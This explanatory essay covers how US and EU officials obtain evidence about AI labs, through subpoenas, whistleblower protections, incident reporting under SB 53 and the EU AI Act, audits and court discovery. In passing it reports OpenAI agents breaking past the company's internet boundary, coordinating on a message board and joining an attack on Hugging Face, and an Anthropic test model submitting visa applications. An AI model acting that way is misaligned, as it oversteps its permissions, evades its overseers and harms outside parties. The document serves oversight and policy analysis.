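The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can demand documents and testimony before suing anyone. A company that refuses may have to defend its refusal in court.

On 14 October 2026 the agency sent such demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. The first account, Curi's (2026) *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, relied on "a person familiar", who said each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that an FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas the same day but declined to say more. The existence of the subpoenas is therefore better sourced than the details of their contents.

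The unnamed source also said that the FTC planned to make top executives testify. Within two weeks, on 26 October, an FTC spokesperson said the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and from individuals at other AI companies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). At the time of that report, the investigation was still open and the agency had not accused either company of breaking the law.

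Officials can misuse a subpoena too. Anthropic had warned investors that it would probably face disproportionate government scrutiny, and the FTC confirmed the demands the day Anthropic began presenting its share offering. Curi thought this seemed to confirm the warning. But the spokesperson named only Anthropic while saying that people elsewhere had received the same demands, so the article is better evidence of what the FTC chose to make public than of whom it is investigating most closely.

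Officials can also subpoena records that the lab does not hold. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that the investigation included METR, which has its own copies of its correspondence with OpenAI, including whatever one of the dismissed researchers sent it. But the FTC normally keeps what it collects confidential, so one agency may learn a great deal from a subpoena while journalists, legislators and other governments learn nothing.

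### Protection for insiders

When an employee goes to a regulator, officials know who the source is and can question that person again. Several laws protect such employees, but each law covers only some of them.

Federal securities rules already forbid companies from stopping people who want to report possible violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In July 2024 OpenAI employees complained to the SEC that the company's agreements did this, and the Washington Post published their letter. The rules don't help an employee whose concern has nothing to do with securities law.

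California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation of the act or a specific danger of catastrophe, such as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments that narrowed which employees the act protects. The act would have done little for the people who documented Altman's conduct in 2023, because Toner was a director, not an employee, and Mira Murati said her concerns were about management.

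From August 2026, the European Union's AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower directive to people who report violations of the act. The directive covers more kinds of people than SB 53, including former employees, contractors and non-executive directors. In some circumstances it also protects people who go to the press, for example if the authorities have failed to act on an earlier report. In November 2025 the European AI Office opened an online channel for reporting violations anonymously. It is less clear how much protection someone who works in San Francisco for an American company would get.

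Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but Congress has not passed it. The bill would protect employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI, even if that failure is legal. They could complain to the Department of Labor and later go to court, and companies could not make them sign these rights away. Grassley had written to OpenAI about its confidentiality agreements in 2024, citing two Washington Post articles. So leaked contracts helped put the subject before Congress.

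A whistleblower's report can be as selective as a leak, but the official who receives it knows who it came from and can ask for the rest of the email thread.

### Incident reports

According to Brookings, SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. The law firm O'Melveny puts the maximum penalty for large developers at $1 million per violation.

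The Hugging Face break-in exposed a gap in these rules. The Mission Local article *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) quoted Jonathan Snow, a state emergency official, as saying the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Most of the law's incident categories require death, injury or a catastrophe. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

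As a result, the public first heard about the attack from its victim. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked the state to strengthen it.

The law also provides another way to warn officials about unreleased models. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that large developers must send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. But these summaries can't cover dangers the company hasn't noticed. OpenAI, for example, did not know its agents were responsible for the attack until Hugging Face had detected it and told the FBI.

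Even when a lab reports an incident, few people see the report. California officials may pass it to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), but the public can't obtain it through a records request. CalMatters (2025) adds that officials may black out parts before legislators read it. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* notes that the state will start publishing anonymised summaries in 2027. An official in another country who wants to check a leaked story about an incident will therefore still have to ask the lab or California.

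*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing California's SB 53, argues that the state must make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. The report's contributors know the subject well, though one has since joined Anthropic and an adviser has joined OpenAI. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* compares with California's.

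The EU's rules may cover more. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them in August 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed a code of practice that requires serious cybersecurity breaches to be reported within five days. An attack like the one on Hugging Face might well qualify.

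The Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force that President Trump set up, told labs in October 2026 to notify the government of incidents immediately. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the order followed an incident in which, a State Department spokesman said, an Anthropic model in testing had submitted visa applications. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the force's warning that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility". The order is not a statute, so the penalty for ignoring it is harder to predict than the penalty under California's law.

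### Audits, courts and the cost of waiting

An audit can reveal more about a model than any witness can. The outside reports on the Hugging Face attack disclosed that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board and about 700 joined the attack. They also disclosed that agents first got past OpenAI's internet boundary on 26 May, and that the company's security systems flagged suspicious activity twice before the evaluations stopped.

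Casar objected that OpenAI had picked the investigators and given them six days of supervised access. The investigators could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, and they could not rule out errors in their AI-assisted analysis. Their findings are still strong evidence of what happened in that period, but they provide little evidence about the weeks before and after it. An official who commissions an audit should decide which dates and data the audit will cover before the lab does.

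Court discovery is more thorough than press reporting but much slower. Sutskever's deposition came more than 22 months after Altman's dismissal, and the trial followed about seven months later. Other people had to make decisions in the meantime. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI turn its business into a public benefit corporation, before the public could read what Sutskever had said about Altman. The two offices may have known more than the public because they could demand documents themselves, which employees, customers and legislators could not do.

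Regulators can move faster than courts. The Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the SEC had subpoenaed OpenAI in December 2023, within weeks of the dismissal. If that is right, the SEC could have had the board's evidence long before anyone else, though it published none of it.

### What to do in the first week

Suppose a newspaper reports, citing two people familiar with the matter, that a lab's chief executive overruled the safety committee to release a model before a share sale, and that a director resigned in protest. The lab calls the story misleading. An official in a state attorney general's office thinks there is a 30 percent chance the main claim is true.

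Whether 30 percent is enough depends on what the official wants to do. Let *B* be the benefit of acting if the report is true and *C* the cost of acting if it is false. Acting is worthwhile if the probability is above

*C* / (*B* + *C*).

A request to preserve records puts little burden on the lab, but lost messages may be impossible to replace. If the benefit is ten times the burden, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9 percent, so the official should send the request. But if a false public accusation that week would do twice as much harm as a true one would do good, the threshold is 2/3, and the official should wait.

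Officials should send the request quickly because people in these disputes don't always keep their messages. Sutskever, for example, sent the directors a disappearing email. The letter from the 15 attorneys general is a useful model for the list of records, since it covered internal reviews, staff complaints and the people who knew about the incident. The attorneys general also told OpenAI not to punish anyone for protected whistleblowing. But they accused the company of "unprecedented and alarming misconduct" based on public reporting. An official can ask for the same records without taking a position on the article.

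The next step is to ask questions that a dated record can answer:

- On what dates did the safety committee consider this model, and what did it decide each time?
- Who approved the release, and when?
- When did the director resign, and did the director give written reasons?
- Did the lab change its release rules in the three months before the launch?

"Did the chief executive put money before safety?" is a poor question to ask a lab in the first week, because the lab will say no and the official will learn nothing. Questions should also leave out details that only a few insiders could know, because the lab might use them to identify the source.

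The official can say publicly that the office has asked the lab for records. The official should wait for documents written before the release, or for testimony from people on both sides, before commenting on why the chief executive acted, imposing penalties, or backing any new law that depends on this one story being true. But if the article suggests that the model is harming people now, the official should ask about that the same day, whoever is right about the committee.

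### Would people write less down?

If officials gain stronger powers to demand records, insiders may keep fewer of them. A researcher who expects a regulator to read every message may raise a worry by phone, and a board may discuss a dismissal without taking notes. Later investigators would then find less evidence.

There is good evidence that companies avoid leaving records for officials to find. In the US government's antitrust case over Google's search business, Judge Amit Mehta wrote in 2024 that he was taken aback by the lengths to which Google went to "avoid creating a paper trail for regulators and litigants". Fear of leaks can also discourage people from leaving records, as it did Sutskever, so leaving the work to reporters would not solve the problem.

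Governments can require labs to keep a few specific records, such as a safety committee's decisions and the logs of a model's actions, and punish companies that don't. Courts can also make deleting records risky. In a case brought by the games company Epic, a judge told jurors they could infer that chats Google had failed to keep would have hurt its case. A lab with thousands of employees will still have to put some things in writing, because it can't run on phone calls alone.

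These measures protect formal records better than candid ones. Nobody can order a researcher to write down a doubt, and written doubts are often the best evidence of what people believed at the time. Officials can discourage less of this candor by keeping their demands narrow and by treating companies that report their own mistakes more gently than those that hide them. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news page from the software vendor Emergent, reports that the Super Intelligence Force urged agencies to limit liability for companies that report critical incidents. Labs might also exploit such leniency by reporting a serious failure early and in vague terms, mainly to escape a penalty. Aviation regulators address part of this problem by waiving penalties only for pilots who report promptly and did not break the rules on purpose.
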